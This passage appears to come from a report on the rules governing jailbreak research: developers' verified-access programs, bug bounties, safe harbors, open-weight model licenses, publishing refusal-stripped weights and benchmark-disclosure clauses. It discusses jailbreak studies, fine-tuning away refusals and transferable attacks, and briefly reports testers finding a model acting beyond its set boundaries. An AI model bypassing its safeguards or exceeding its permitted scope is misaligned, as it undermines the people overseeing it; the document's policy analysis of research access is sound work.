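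The team couldn't use the 190 answers to judge how well the public model's safeguards work, because GPT-5.6-Cyber has different ones. But a jailbroken model sometimes gives a muddled or incomplete answer, and the team could judge how much a jailbreak helps an attacker by comparing that answer with one GPT-5.6-Cyber gave without being jailbroken.

### What members get and what they accept

By late November 2026, OpenAI's help pages described these levels of access:

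| Access | Who may apply | What OpenAI relaxes | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Nothing | Ordinary terms |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies, governments | Refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Individuals need an identity check, a paid plan and a hardware security key |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses; a few individuals have it by exception | Refusals on newer general models too; adds GPT-5.6 Cyber | Separate approval, single sign-on |
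| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations approved for this model | Adds GPT-6 Cyber | Verified security setup; by default, API use only from listed internet addresses |

In August OpenAI described Red as open to approved individuals as well as organisations, but it now says that individuals can't apply. Under Blue, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards. A researcher without an employer can therefore get fewer refusals, but generally not on OpenAI's latest models.

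An organisation applies by filling in a form, and Persona, an identity-checking company, verifies that the business is real. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself, considering the intended use, the risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. That last criterion could favour almost any applicant OpenAI thinks well of. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

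OpenAI can probably connect members' prompts to a verified name or company. It lists monitoring among its controls, and approval doesn't include zero data retention, which an organisation has to arrange separately. Approval doesn't relax the safeguards automatically either. An administrator has to enable the relaxed safeguards for particular people or projects, and some users then have to turn them on before sending a request.

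An individual can lose access to Daybreak by turning off the required account security or removing their last qualifying hardware key. This is much less serious than a ban, because the person keeps their ChatGPT account and conversations. But OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or tell applicants which part they failed.

OpenAI has required members to follow its usage policies since the launch. They must also accept a Cyber Abuse Policy, which forbids even dual-use work if the user lacks authorization or exceeds it. Members may test only systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. A Red member may attack a client's firewall with the client's consent, but would need OpenAI's permission to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra, because its safeguards belong to OpenAI. The Daybreak tool called Daybreak Red Team is for authorized security assessments, though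 its name could suggest jailbreak testing.

Joining could spoil the university team's study. If somebody left the relaxed setting on, the team would be measuring safeguards that don't apply to most users. With the setting off, the team would be testing the ordinary product under the ordinary rules, and its members' passports would still be on file.

### The access that disappeared in August

On 19 August 2026 several members found that they had lost access to Daybreak Blue. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one said that OpenAI had approved them on 11 August, and another had used the program for more than a month. Several had received no warning. Five researchers told TechCrunch that they had lost access, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI blamed a technical error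 and told one of the five that "this was an issue on our end". The company was tightening its security at the time, which made it easy to suspect a deliberate purge.

OpenAI asked the affected members to verify their identity again, but several who tried were rejected or couldn't start the process. One reported that the page blocked further attempts after three rejections. Support staff told the user who started *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that OpenAI was at fault, but that they could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result.

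OpenAI has described the fault in two slightly different ways. On the forum, it said that a technical issue had left some users' access inactive, which sounds as if properly approved users lost access by accident. On its help page, it says that it corrected an issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts, which could mean that it had approved some people by mistake and then revoked their approval. That would better explain the later rejections, though a faulty second check would also explain them. OpenAI calls the episode its own error and has apologised.

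Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI was punishing anyone for their findings. The individual stories come from unverified posts, but OpenAI confirmed in its apology that members lost access through no misconduct of their own. It hasn't said how many. For someone halfway through a project, losing access by accident does as much damage as losing it as a penalty, and proving good behaviour doesn't restore it.

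### Anthropic's two verification programs

Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, which do for Claude roughly what Daybreak does for OpenAI's models. People in those fields apply, and Anthropic adjusts the safeguards that would otherwise block their work. A verified security researcher may get help with an exploit, and a verified biologist may get help with an experiment that the ordinary classifier would block.

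Anthropic's usage policy doesn't connect these programs to the jailbreak clause, so the safest reading is that members still need separate authorization to attack Claude's guardrails. Members also have no obvious protection from the rest of the policy, including suspension on suspicion, and may be subject to data-retention rules such as the 30-day rule for Fable 5.

Authorization is harder to verify in the biology program than in the security one. A security researcher can show a letter from the owner of the server she is testing, but nobody owns a virus in a way that would let them consent to research on it. Checking a scientist's passport and employer doesn't establish what the work is for, and even a sincere scientist may not know. Verification would have been little help to the researchers Anthropic described in September, because they worked in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer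 Claude. It would be more useful to a vaccine researcher in a supported country whose grant application keeps setting off the classifier.

### Permission to attack the safeguards

Researcher access programs mostly provide free use. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given outside researchers API credits. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI offered 100,000 academics free access to its advanced models through 2027. Each academic can invite four collaborators from the same institution. This would save the university team money, but a free account presumably comes with the same usage policy as a paid one, including the ban on unsolicited safety testing.

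Invited red teamers have permission, because the developer picks them and agrees with them what they may attack. OpenAI did this when it asked the UK AI Security Institute to test GPT-5.3-Codex. It also set up a red teaming network in 2023 and took applications from outside experts. However, invited testers aren't always asked to test a model's safeguards. Some outside cyber evaluations are run with the safeguards deliberately lowered to measure what the model can do (OpenAI, 2026). Testers then learn how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, but little about how easily a user could remove them.

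A bug bounty can authorize jailbreaks if its scope includes them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered rewards for universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole set of forbidden questions. The permission covers only the models, topics and dates in the announcement, so a bounty for biological questions doesn't authorize a study of fraud.

Outside these schemes, a researcher has to ask for an individual exception. xAI's 2025 acceptable use policy was unusually direct about this and prohibited users from circumventing safeguards unless they were official red teamers or had the company's written authorization. Google reserves the right to make exceptions to its generative AI policy for several reasons, including scientific and educational work. Neither provision lists a contact for requests, nor do Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies.

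The university team's other option is to rely on a published safe-harbor promise. Microsoft and Meta attach such promises to their bug bounties, generally to cover research within a bounty's scope. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues objected that Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI went further than most that year. After seeing an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal, it extended its promise to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though they still found the scope ambiguous. The team's work seems to fit those categories well. But OpenAI's November 2026 usage policy bans unsolicited safety testing and doesn't mention the promise, so the team would be wise to get written confirmation before relying on it.

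An outsider can therefore find out how to apply for Daybreak in a few minutes, but may spend weeks working out how to ask for permission to jailbreak. The team can try the contact address for vulnerability reports, any open bounty, and an account representative if the university has one. The request should name the account, the models, the dates, the kinds of forbidden output and the number of prompts, and explain how the team will store the replies. A reply of only "sounds interesting, go ahead" would be nearly worthless, because the sender may have no authority over enforcement and the classifier has no access to the email. The developer needs to record the permission on the account itself, or the software may still suspend the account.

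### Who gets left out

Developers choose who takes part in all of these arrangements except a published safe harbor. This matters less for Daybreak, where members mostly look for flaws in other people's products and OpenAI has little reason to reject somebody good at it. A jailbreak researcher, by contrast, is asking the company to help with work that could embarrass it. Even an honest developer could distort the results by preferring researchers it knows, who have been discreet before and whose questions it finds interesting. Readers of the published work couldn't see who had been turned down.

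Independent researchers have the most trouble. Daybreak Red isn't open to them, and they pay for their own subscription and security key. Some people with employers have trouble too. Individual applicants need Advanced Account Security, which OpenAI doesn't offer on accounts managed by an enterprise or tied to an email domain that an organisation has claimed. A doctoral student whose university has claimed its domain must either use a private account or persuade the university to apply. Persuading the university may take months and involve an administrator who has no interest in cybersecurity.

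Nonprofits, open-source maintainers and critical infrastructure organisations can apply for subsidised access through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* page, though approval isn't guaranteed. The criteria concern what the applicant protects, so a researcher who only breaks systems would have to describe the work carefully.

Nationality and location exclude others. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and won't approve accounts where it is unavailable. Governments can also restrict access. After the June 2026 export controls shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a group of US organisations got Mythos 5 back first under a separate government approval, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (2026). ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a digest from an Australian think tank, reports that G7 leaders discussed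 a "trusted partners" framework for allied access. Such a framework might help a hospital in Melbourne, but it would not help a jailbreak researcher in Nairobi, who may be best placed to test a model's safeguards in Swahili.

Access programs can also exclude people who need relaxed safeguards in an emergency but haven't applied beforehand. Even Hugging Face, a well-known company, joined OpenAI's program only after the July attack on its systems. By then it had used an open-weight model to reconstruct about 17,600 logged events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

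Permission from one developer doesn't bind another, which makes comparative studies particularly difficult. Suppose the university team wants to compare five developers' safeguards and has a 40% chance of getting permission from each, independently. It can expect two approvals and has only about a 1% chance of getting all five. The two companies that agree may also be the ones most confident in their safeguards, so a ranking based on volunteers could make the industry look safer than it is.

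### What developers get from vetting

A developer would probably keep GPT-5.6-Cyber to itself if it couldn't vet users. The model's safeguards are weak enough that it completes 95% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, and OpenAI has used it to find serious vulnerabilities, including one in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Giving the model to selected defenders seems better than giving it to everyone or no one. SpecterOps, a security company with early access, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't managed after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose that testimonial, but it still shows what vetting can make available.

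The hardware keys may inconvenience honest members, but they also make accounts harder to steal. Criminals already use stolen AI accounts, and a stolen Red account would be far more useful to them than an ordinary one.

Even well-chosen testers can lose control of a test. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the boundaries set for it. Both were trusted organisations, and nobody suggested that they meant harm. A less experienced university group might not notice such an incident. When a model can act on real systems, a developer therefore has reason to ask about a tester's facilities as well as their motives.

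These arguments apply less directly to the university team. It wants to test the model that everyone else can use, not a more dangerous one, and asks only for an assurance that the company won't close its account for doing so. If the team requests only text and stores the replies securely, no agent can escape from the laboratory. One could conclude that the developer should grant permission freely.

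But permission to keep trying is valuable in itself. At the 1% success rate in the team's example, someone who asks one forbidden question in 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting an answer. Normally the developer might close the account long before the 300th attempt, but if a misuser lied to obtain research status, the developer would have promised to leave the account open.

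The harm from such a lie depends on the topic, so a developer could vary its checks by topic. It could require only a registered account and a short plan for low-risk topics, and reserve interviews, institutional references and supervised tests for the few where misuse could cause mass casualties. Most of the team's 200 requests might then need very little vetting, and refusing the rest wouldn't stop the study.

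### Letting someone else decide

Longpre and colleagues propose letting universities or nonprofits vet researchers. The developer would agree in advance to accept their decisions, so it couldn't reject researchers merely for criticizing it. A university already knows who its staff are and can discipline them. But it may approve its own people too readily, or be afraid to approve research that could annoy a company that funds its laboratories. Independent researchers would need a nonprofit to vouch for them, and that nonprofit would need funding. If developers paid for it, the nonprofit would have to show that it wasn't working for them.

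An outside body that vets researchers, such as a university, could mistakenly approve someone who then extracts a weapon recipe from a model and uses it. The public would blame the company whose model supplied the recipe, so the company has good reason to want a veto. A compromise would let the company refuse or suspend an approved researcher only for stated reasons, which the outside body could review.

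Independent appeals would leave the first decision with the developer. They would need much less administration than advance vetting, because reviewers would consider only cases in which the developer had suspended or refused someone. They would also help researchers who didn't know they needed permission. But an appeal can take weeks, and the researcher loses that time even if it succeeds. Appeals would help most if the developer had to preserve the account's data while the appeal was pending, and if the panel could order reinstatement rather than only recommend it.

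*Structured Access for Third Party Research* proposes giving researchers the minimum access they need for their work, for example through a dedicated programming interface. A jailbreak team might get an interface with the public model and its safeguards, a fixed version number, and no automatic suspensions. This would protect the study better than a letter of permission, because enforcement software would identify the source of the traffic. But the developer would have to keep the interface identical to the public product, and outsiders would need some way to check this.

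The research addendum that Davidson and colleagues suggest would let researchers rely on the contract without negotiating each study. If several developers adopted the same wording, the five-company comparison would also become much easier. Drafting the addendum is the hard part. One that permits "genuine research, subject to our approval" adds nothing to existing clauses. A useful addendum would explicitly allow researchers to circumvent safeguards, list the excluded topics, and require enforcement teams to follow it.

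HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms, has published safe-harbor terms for good-faith AI research that any company can adopt. A company that adopts them agrees to treat such research as authorized, not to take legal action over it, and to waive conflicting restrictions in its own terms, such as clauses against circumvention. The terms bind only companies that adopt them, and a company can waive restrictions only for systems it controls. A promise not to sue also doesn't rule out an account ban, which is the more likely penalty, so the team should check whether the company has also promised to leave accounts open.

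The advantage of a conduct-based safe harbor over every form of vetting is that nobody has to be admitted. Goldman reported in *Experts call for legal 'safe harbor'* that the 2024 proposal was meant to cover journalists and artists as well as academics. Reid Southen, the concept artist who tested Midjourney, would have had no ethics committee and might have failed an institutional check. Under a safe harbor, he would have had to show only that he had tested carefully and reported what he found. However, without vetting, the developer would have learned who he was rather late.

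The European Union comes closest to offering official protection. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing and publishing. Technical retaliation presumably includes closing an account. The evaluators must avoid disrupting the service, misusing personal data or creating serious risks to the public, and must follow the company's disclosure procedure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

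The protection covers evaluators who have been given access under the code. The university team can't claim it just by behaving well, but it can apply for access, and the company assesses the application. The code asks companies to publish the criteria they use, which gives rejected applicants a basis for asking why they were turned down that the circumvention clauses don't provide.

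## Licenses for downloadable models

A university team can test an open-weight model on its own computers without anyone's approval. The developer has no account to suspend, so it can rely only on the license, which sets the terms for copying and using the weights. Henderson and Lemley point out that once a company has released weights openly, it can enforce its terms only by looking for misuse and then taking legal action.

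A team needs its own hardware to have this independence. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the page for a small model released in August 2026, offers a compressed version that fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a far larger model that needs two Mac Studio computers with a combined terabyte of memory. A team that can't afford these computers can rent the model from a company such as Together AI or Fireworks, but it then needs an account again and must follow that company's terms.

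### Which licenses forbid bypassing safeguards

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans circumvention in much the same way as the terms for hosted products. Users may not "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", or help anyone else do so. The policy has no research exception. It gives addresses for reporting bugs, risky outputs and other problems that could lead to a violation, but a researcher who reports a jailbreak there may have to describe her own breach.

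Meta lists deliberate circumvention as an example of a violation under the heading "Violate the law or others' rights", so she would have a weak argument that the clause covers only unlawful circumvention.

Meta had the same clause in its *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024. For an earlier model, Chameleon, Meta left out the word "intentionally". This matters to people who adapt a model because further training can weaken its safeguards by accident. Meta lets developers train Llama for languages it doesn't officially support, provided they follow the license and the use policy. A developer who trained a model for Swahili and accidentally made it refuse less often wouldn't have broken the Llama 4 clause, but might have broken Chameleon's.

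The Llama 4 clause also doesn't specify whose safety measures it protects. The university team could therefore breach Meta's policy as well as OpenAI's if it used Llama 4 to write jailbreaks for an OpenAI model. An open-weight model is a safe replacement for Claude for writing jailbreaks only if its license allows that use.

Google wrote its own terms for Gemma, its family of open-weight models, and used them up to Gemma 3 in 2025. The accompanying prohibited use policy forbids attempts to bypass safety filters. It also forbids deliberately driving the model to act against the policy, which closely describes a jailbreak study.

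Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, let people copy and modify a model but forbid a list of harmful uses. The best-known version, OpenRAIL, came with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Henderson and Lemley quote bans on giving medical advice, harassing people and spreading false information to harm others. The list doesn't include bypassing safeguards, so a researcher who does that breaks the license only if she uses the model for something on the list.

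Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive software licenses that long predate their use for models. They don't restrict jailbreaks or harmful uses, though the law still applies.

| License | Bypassing safeguards | Harmful uses | Publishing a modified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Forbidden if deliberate | Forbidden | Allowed with Meta's license and notice, and a name starting with "Llama"; use policy still applies |
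| Gemma terms, as used for Gemma 3 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if the use restrictions are passed on |
| OpenRAIL, as used for Stable Diffusion | Not mentioned | Forbidden | Allowed if the use restrictions are passed on |
| Apache 2.0 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Allowed with the license, existing notices and a note of what changed |
| MIT | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Allowed with the copyright and license notice |

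### What the main model families use

Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old". Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, reported that Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK, also welcomed the lack of commercial restrictions. Brock noted that Meta had released the weights but not the training data or code.

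Two months later Meta released the much more capable Muse Spark Open under a new Muse Model License. Meta describes the license's commercial terms as limited and says many developers can use the model for free. A researcher who has read the Muse Glimmer license therefore can't assume the same rules apply to Muse Spark Open, Meta's best open-weight model.

The leading Chinese developers mostly chose permissive licenses in 2025. DeepSeek's R1, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo models use the MIT license. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT license, whose only added requirement is that very large commercial products display the model's name. The French company Mistral has used Apache 2.0 or a more restrictive research license, depending on the model. Google appears to have switched to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4 in 2026.

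Developers choose a license for each release, so the licenses in these examples may not apply to later models such as GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. The team should read the license supplied with the exact version it downloads and keep a copy with its data. A copy is especially useful for Llama, because Meta's license refers users to a use policy on a website, which Meta could change.

### The university team downloads two models

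Suppose the team sends its 200 plain requests and 10,000 variants to both Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer on its own machines.

With Llama 4, the plain requests cause few problems as long as the model refuses them. If it complies with a request for malware, the team has broken a separate rule against generating malicious code. The variants, probably all 10,000 of them, breach Meta's circumvention clause. That clause covers "any action" to circumvent a safety measure, so it leaves much less doubt than Anthropic's about whether a failed attempt counts.

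Meta doesn't grant individuals domiciled in the European Union, or companies with their principal place of business there, the usual rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta's policy doesn't mention universities, so a professor in Paris would need legal advice before downloading one of these models.

None of this arises with Muse Glimmer, because its Apache 2.0 license lets the team use the model and doesn't restrict what the team may ask it. The team still has to obey the law, for example by not requesting material that is illegal to possess.

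In practice the two studies would run in much the same way, since Meta can't see either of them. It would most likely learn about the Llama study from the published paper. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets the company end the license of anyone who breaches any term, and that person must then delete the model and stop using it. The termination clause doesn't require a warning or provide for an appeal. The team would still lose less than it would from an account ban. It would have to delete the model and its documentation, but it could keep the replies it had saved, and therefore its results. If a reviewer asked for more prompts, the team couldn't lawfully run them.

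Both studies would carry very little practical risk for the team. But a university lawyer may refuse to approve a deliberate breach, however unlikely Meta is to act. The Muse Glimmer study avoids this problem because it involves no such breach.

### Publishing a model that no longer refuses

The case is harder when a researcher trains a downloaded model further until it stops refusing forbidden requests, then publishes the modified weights. She may want others to check her findings, study what changed inside the model, or test defences against such tampering. But anyone who downloads her version can get the forbidden output without a jailbreak.

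A researcher who deliberately removes Llama 4's safety measures breaches its use policy, and publishing the modified model arguably helps others avoid those measures too. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* also requires her to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name, so a model made in breach of the policy would carry Meta's brand. The policy also forbids hiding a system's known dangers from its users. If she follows that rule by describing the model honestly, she gives Meta written evidence that she removed the safety measures.

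A researcher may remove the refusals from an Apache-licensed model and publish the result, provided she includes the license, keeps the existing notices and marks the files she changed. OpenRAIL licenses don't forbid this either, but she has to pass on their ban on harmful uses. She has no way of knowing whether the people who download her model respect that ban.

A model's license is a poor guide to whether a researcher should publish her modified version. Good-faith research includes taking care to avoid harm, and she can't recall the weights once others have copied them. Publishing them may be acceptable for a small model with little dangerous knowledge. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, she could publish her measurements and share the weights only with researchers she has vetted. Llama's policy forbids her to make the modified model in either case, while Apache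 2.0 allows her to release it publicly in both.

### How a licensor could respond

The licensor could begin by ending the researcher's license. Llama's license would then require her to delete her copies, but Meta couldn't see whether she had, and other people's copies would remain.

Asking the website that hosts the model to remove it would be more effective. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner can send the host a takedown notice. The host normally removes the file to protect itself from liability. If the uploader objects, the host can generally restore the file unless the owner goes to court. A host may also remove a model under its own content rules, regardless of copyright. The researcher has an account with the host, so publishing the model exposes her again to the risk of an account ban, which she avoided by running the model herself.

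In 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to unofficial sites that were distributing its Llama model. Henderson and Lemley report that it gave up as copies spread and people began contesting the requests. Meta was trying to stop distribution of the model, not punish anyone for testing its safeguards, but the episode suggests that a licensor would struggle to remove a modified model after a few thousand people have downloaded it.

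A licensor's last resort is to sue, but none appears to have sued a researcher for jailbreaking a downloaded model or removing its refusals. In 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. That case relied on California's unfair competition law rather than on the developers' licenses.

California's AI Transparency Act requires a company to revoke a license within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has altered the licensed system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. Removing only the system's refusals wouldn't trigger this requirement.

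For a contract claim, Meta would have to show that the researcher agreed to the license. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official source has to click to accept the license. But Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the license changed or missing. Meta tries to cover these copies by stating in the Llama 3.2 license that using any part of the model counts as agreement, but that term would be hard to enforce against someone who never saw the license.

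Meta could also rely on the indemnity in the Llama 3.2 license, which covers claims by third parties "arising out of or related to your use or distribution" of the model. This is more likely to affect the researcher than the university team, because strangers can use the model she distributes to hurt people.

### Why copyright in the weights matters

A licensor would be much stronger legally if it owned the copyright in the weights. Copyright applies to everyone, so the licensor could then sue people who had never agreed to the license. If the owner registered the work in time, US law also allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement without proof of loss.

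Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects weights, for two main reasons. First, US copyright requires a human author, and although engineers choose the training data and methods, an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers. The Copyright Office treats someone who prompts an image generator like a client who gives instructions to an artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison fits training at least as well. Second, copyright doesn't protect a procedure or method of operation, and weights are essentially a procedure for turning an input into an output.

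A developer could reply that copyright protects compiled software, which, like model weights, is a long string of numbers that no human can easily read. Henderson and Lemley answer that compiled software is a translation of code a programmer wrote, while weights are not translated from any such code.

They also doubt that weights are protected as a collection of training data. Developers don't own most of that data, and gathering everything available online involves little creative choice. A developer would also be reluctant to argue this while denying in other lawsuits that its model contains copies of other people's work. The software that runs the weights is probably protected, but users can replace it with another program.

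These are predictions about US law, and a court could disagree, particularly about a model whose developer shaped it in unusual detail. The answer could also differ abroad, for example in the European Union, which has a separate legal right in databases that the United States lacks.

Even if copyright protects the weights, Henderson and Lemley explain that a copyright suit can enforce only license limits tied to the copyright owner's rights, such as copying and distribution. Sending a jailbreak prompt to a downloaded model has little to do with either, so the university team would mainly face a contract claim.

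A researcher who publishes modified weights copies and distributes them. If Meta has a copyright in the weights, its claim against her is fairly strong. If it doesn't, some courts would hold that copyright law preempts a contract claim over distribution.

Developers have nevertheless relied on these licenses when dealing with governments. When the US Commerce Department asked about the harm open models might do, Meta answered in 2024 that its Llama 2 use policy prohibited certain high-risk uses. Henderson and Lemley advise policymakers not to rely heavily on such assurances until a court has tested the terms.

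### What a downloaded model can't replace

Some safeguards come with the weights. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes how developers often remove material relevant to forbidden requests from training data, then use human feedback to make forbidden outputs less likely. A team can test the effects of both on a downloaded model and keep that exact version for years, so another group can repeat the study even if the developer changes the product or its terms.

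A downloaded model comes without the filters and account monitoring that a developer runs around a hosted product. Meta strongly recommends that people who deploy Muse Glimmer add their own guardrails, and for common uses it evaluated the model together with filters on prompts and replies. A study of the weights alone would therefore test a different system from the one Meta evaluated for those uses.

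Suppose 5% of the team's variants get forbidden text out of a downloaded model. If a company offered the same model behind a filter that caught 80% of those replies, the success rate would fall to 1%. If the filter caught 98%, the rate would fall to 0.1%. The team can't learn from the weights what share the filter would catch. The filter may also catch some jailbreaks much more often than others, which could change their ranking.

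Results don't necessarily carry over between open models either. Meta tested three models of similar size with attacks that try to hijack an AI agent. The attacks succeeded 25.6% of the time against Google's Gemma 4, 28.4% against Meta's own Muse Glimmer and 40.3% against Alibaba's Qwen3.6. Although Meta tested its own model, the comparison is somewhat easier to believe because that model didn't come first.

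The downloadable and hosted versions of a model can behave differently. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because it was going to release the weights, so a jailbreak that fails on the download might work on the hosted version. Compression could also make tests on a download misleading. Meta found that the smallest build of Muse Glimmer lost about 1% on common benchmarks, but those benchmarks measured accuracy, and a model could stay as accurate while refusing more or less often.

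Henderson and Lemley cite *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023), which showed that jailbreaks developed on open-weight models also worked on some closed ones. A research team could use this approach to do most of its work offline and send only its 100 most promising prompts to a hosted model. Sending 100 prompts would attract far less attention than sending 10,000, but the team would still need an account that the developer could close.

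## Contract terms that limit publishing test results

Even with permission to jailbreak a model, the university team might not be free to publish what it finds. A publication restriction is a contract term that limits the release of test results about a product. It is often in a different document from the circumvention clause, so a researcher who reads only the usage policy can miss it. The summary table by Davidson and colleagues wouldn't help, because none of its 15 categories of forbidden uses concerns publication.

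Four kinds of term can get in the way:

| Term | What it would mean for the university team |
|---|---|
| Benchmark ban | The team may run its 10,000 prompts but needs the company's approval to publish the success rate |
| Condition on publishing | The team may publish if it does something in return, such as disclosing its full method |
| Confidentiality agreement | The team gets early or special access and promises to keep some of what it learns secret |
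| Competing-model clause | The team may publish its paper but could have trouble releasing the model's replies as a dataset |

### How database companies came to ban benchmarks

In 1982 David DeWitt, then an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill developed a benchmark, a standard set of tests, for comparing databases. They ran it on several databases and published the results. Oracle's was very slow, according to Dyck (2002) in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*. DeWitt told Dyck that Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, had phoned the department chair and said, "You have to fire this guy."

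The university kept DeWitt, but Oracle and most of its competitors began to forbid customers from publishing benchmark results. Such terms became known as DeWitt clauses. IBM still didn't have one in 2002, which DeWitt thought was to the company's credit.

Microsoft's license for its SQL Server database barred customers from disclosing benchmark results "without Microsoft's prior written approval", rather than banning publication outright (Moran, 2003, *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause*). But a company that approves each result can let through only the flattering ones. Suppose five teams measure a model's jailbreak rate and get 0.4%, 0.7%, 1.0%, 1.3% and 1.6%. If the developer approves only results of 1% or lower, every published figure is accurate, but the published average is 0.7%, while the average of all five is 1%.

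Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) explains that these clauses are a primary reason published comparisons often leave the databases unnamed. Leaving the model unnamed would work badly in a jailbreak study, because a hospital choosing a chatbot couldn't do much with a finding that "Model B" gives out dangerous advice, and other researchers couldn't check it. The developer could probably still recognise its own model from its logs.

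Databricks, which sells data software, also had a DeWitt clause until 2021. Small Datum (2021), a blog about databases, reports that Databricks published a very good result for its own product and a less impressive one for its competitor Snowflake. Databricks then changed its license to let customers publish results, provided that it could publish tests of their products too. Snowflake quickly replied with its own result, which anyone could repeat for about $300. Although Databricks dropped its ban when it had a good result to promote, customers still got results they could check.

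### Benchmark terms in cloud contracts

A team that reaches a model through a cloud company also has to check that company's rules on benchmarks. Amazon's AWS (2026) lets customers run and publish "benchmarks or comparative tests or evaluations" of its services. That wording is broad enough to cover a jailbreak study of a model on Bedrock, its service for generative AI. Customers must publish everything needed to replicate the test along with their results, and give AWS the same information. They also agree that AWS may test the customers' products and publish the results, even if the customers' terms forbid it.

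The right to a return test matters little to a university, because it probably has no competing product. A company that sells its own AI filter might hesitate. The replication rule is a bigger problem for the team. Careful jailbreak papers often leave out the prompts that worked so that readers can't copy them. AWS's rule has no exception for dangerous details, and another group could hardly replicate the success rate without the roughly 100 prompts that got through. The team would have to publish working jailbreaks, leave its success rate unpublished, or ask AWS to waive the rule. AWS probably wrote the rule with tests of speed and cost in mind and might well agree to waive it.

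Google Cloud's general service terms may be stricter. According to *DeWitt Clause*, a post on a Google developer forum, customers who want to publish benchmark results must get Google's written consent, supply the details of the test and let Google run tests in return. The post asks about databases, but the clause it cites is in the general service terms, so a team testing a model on Google Cloud would need to check the current wording.

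Blanket bans on publishing benchmarks seem to be less common among AI developers than they were among database companies. OpenAI expressly allows benchmarking that follows its other rules. Some developers instead restrict the use of outputs for benchmarking. Henderson and Lemley quote the policy for Aya Expanse, an open-weight model from Cohere, which forbids generating outputs for commercial purposes, including to "benchmark" products or services. That clause probably wouldn't affect the university team, but it would affect a company that sells safety tests.

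### Stricter rules for previews

Companies often release a new model as a preview before making it generally available. Researchers want to test it immediately, but preview terms can be much stricter than the ordinary ones.

Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers to "disclose Generated Output to a third party" without Google's written permission. A team testing jailbreaks on these products could perhaps still publish its success rate, since a percentage isn't generated output, but it couldn't quote the model's replies in the paper. It might not even be able to show them to a co-author at another university or to a journal's reviewers, who are presumably third parties too.

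Google exempts a list of previews from its disclosure ban when customers use them through its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The list includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, several other well-known models and paid previews, so many researchers will never face the restriction. They still need to check that the list covers the exact model and route they plan to use. Google Cloud's September 2025 terms banned disclosure, and by April 2026 the terms also limited the restricted products to evaluation and testing. A jailbreak study fits that purpose, but the team still couldn't show outsiders the evidence.

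AWS goes further with its beta services, which include previews. It owns customers' observations about a beta service's performance, and customers may use them only to evaluate the service internally. AWS also treats those observations, and even the beta service's existence, as confidential. Confidentiality rules usually don't cover information that is already public, so a customer could presumably mention a preview that AWS had announced, but that exception wouldn't cover a jailbreak rate known only to the research team. The easiest solution is to wait for the general release, when AWS's ordinary benchmark rule would apply, although the public would already be using the product by then.

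### OpenAI's publication policy

OpenAI bans unsolicited safety testing, but in its *Sharing & publication policy* it welcomes research publications about its API and doesn't ask to approve them first. The company writes that it wants the wider world to be able to evaluate its products and understand their weaknesses. For its researcher access program, it lists misuse as an important topic and asks what red-teaming approaches people could develop.

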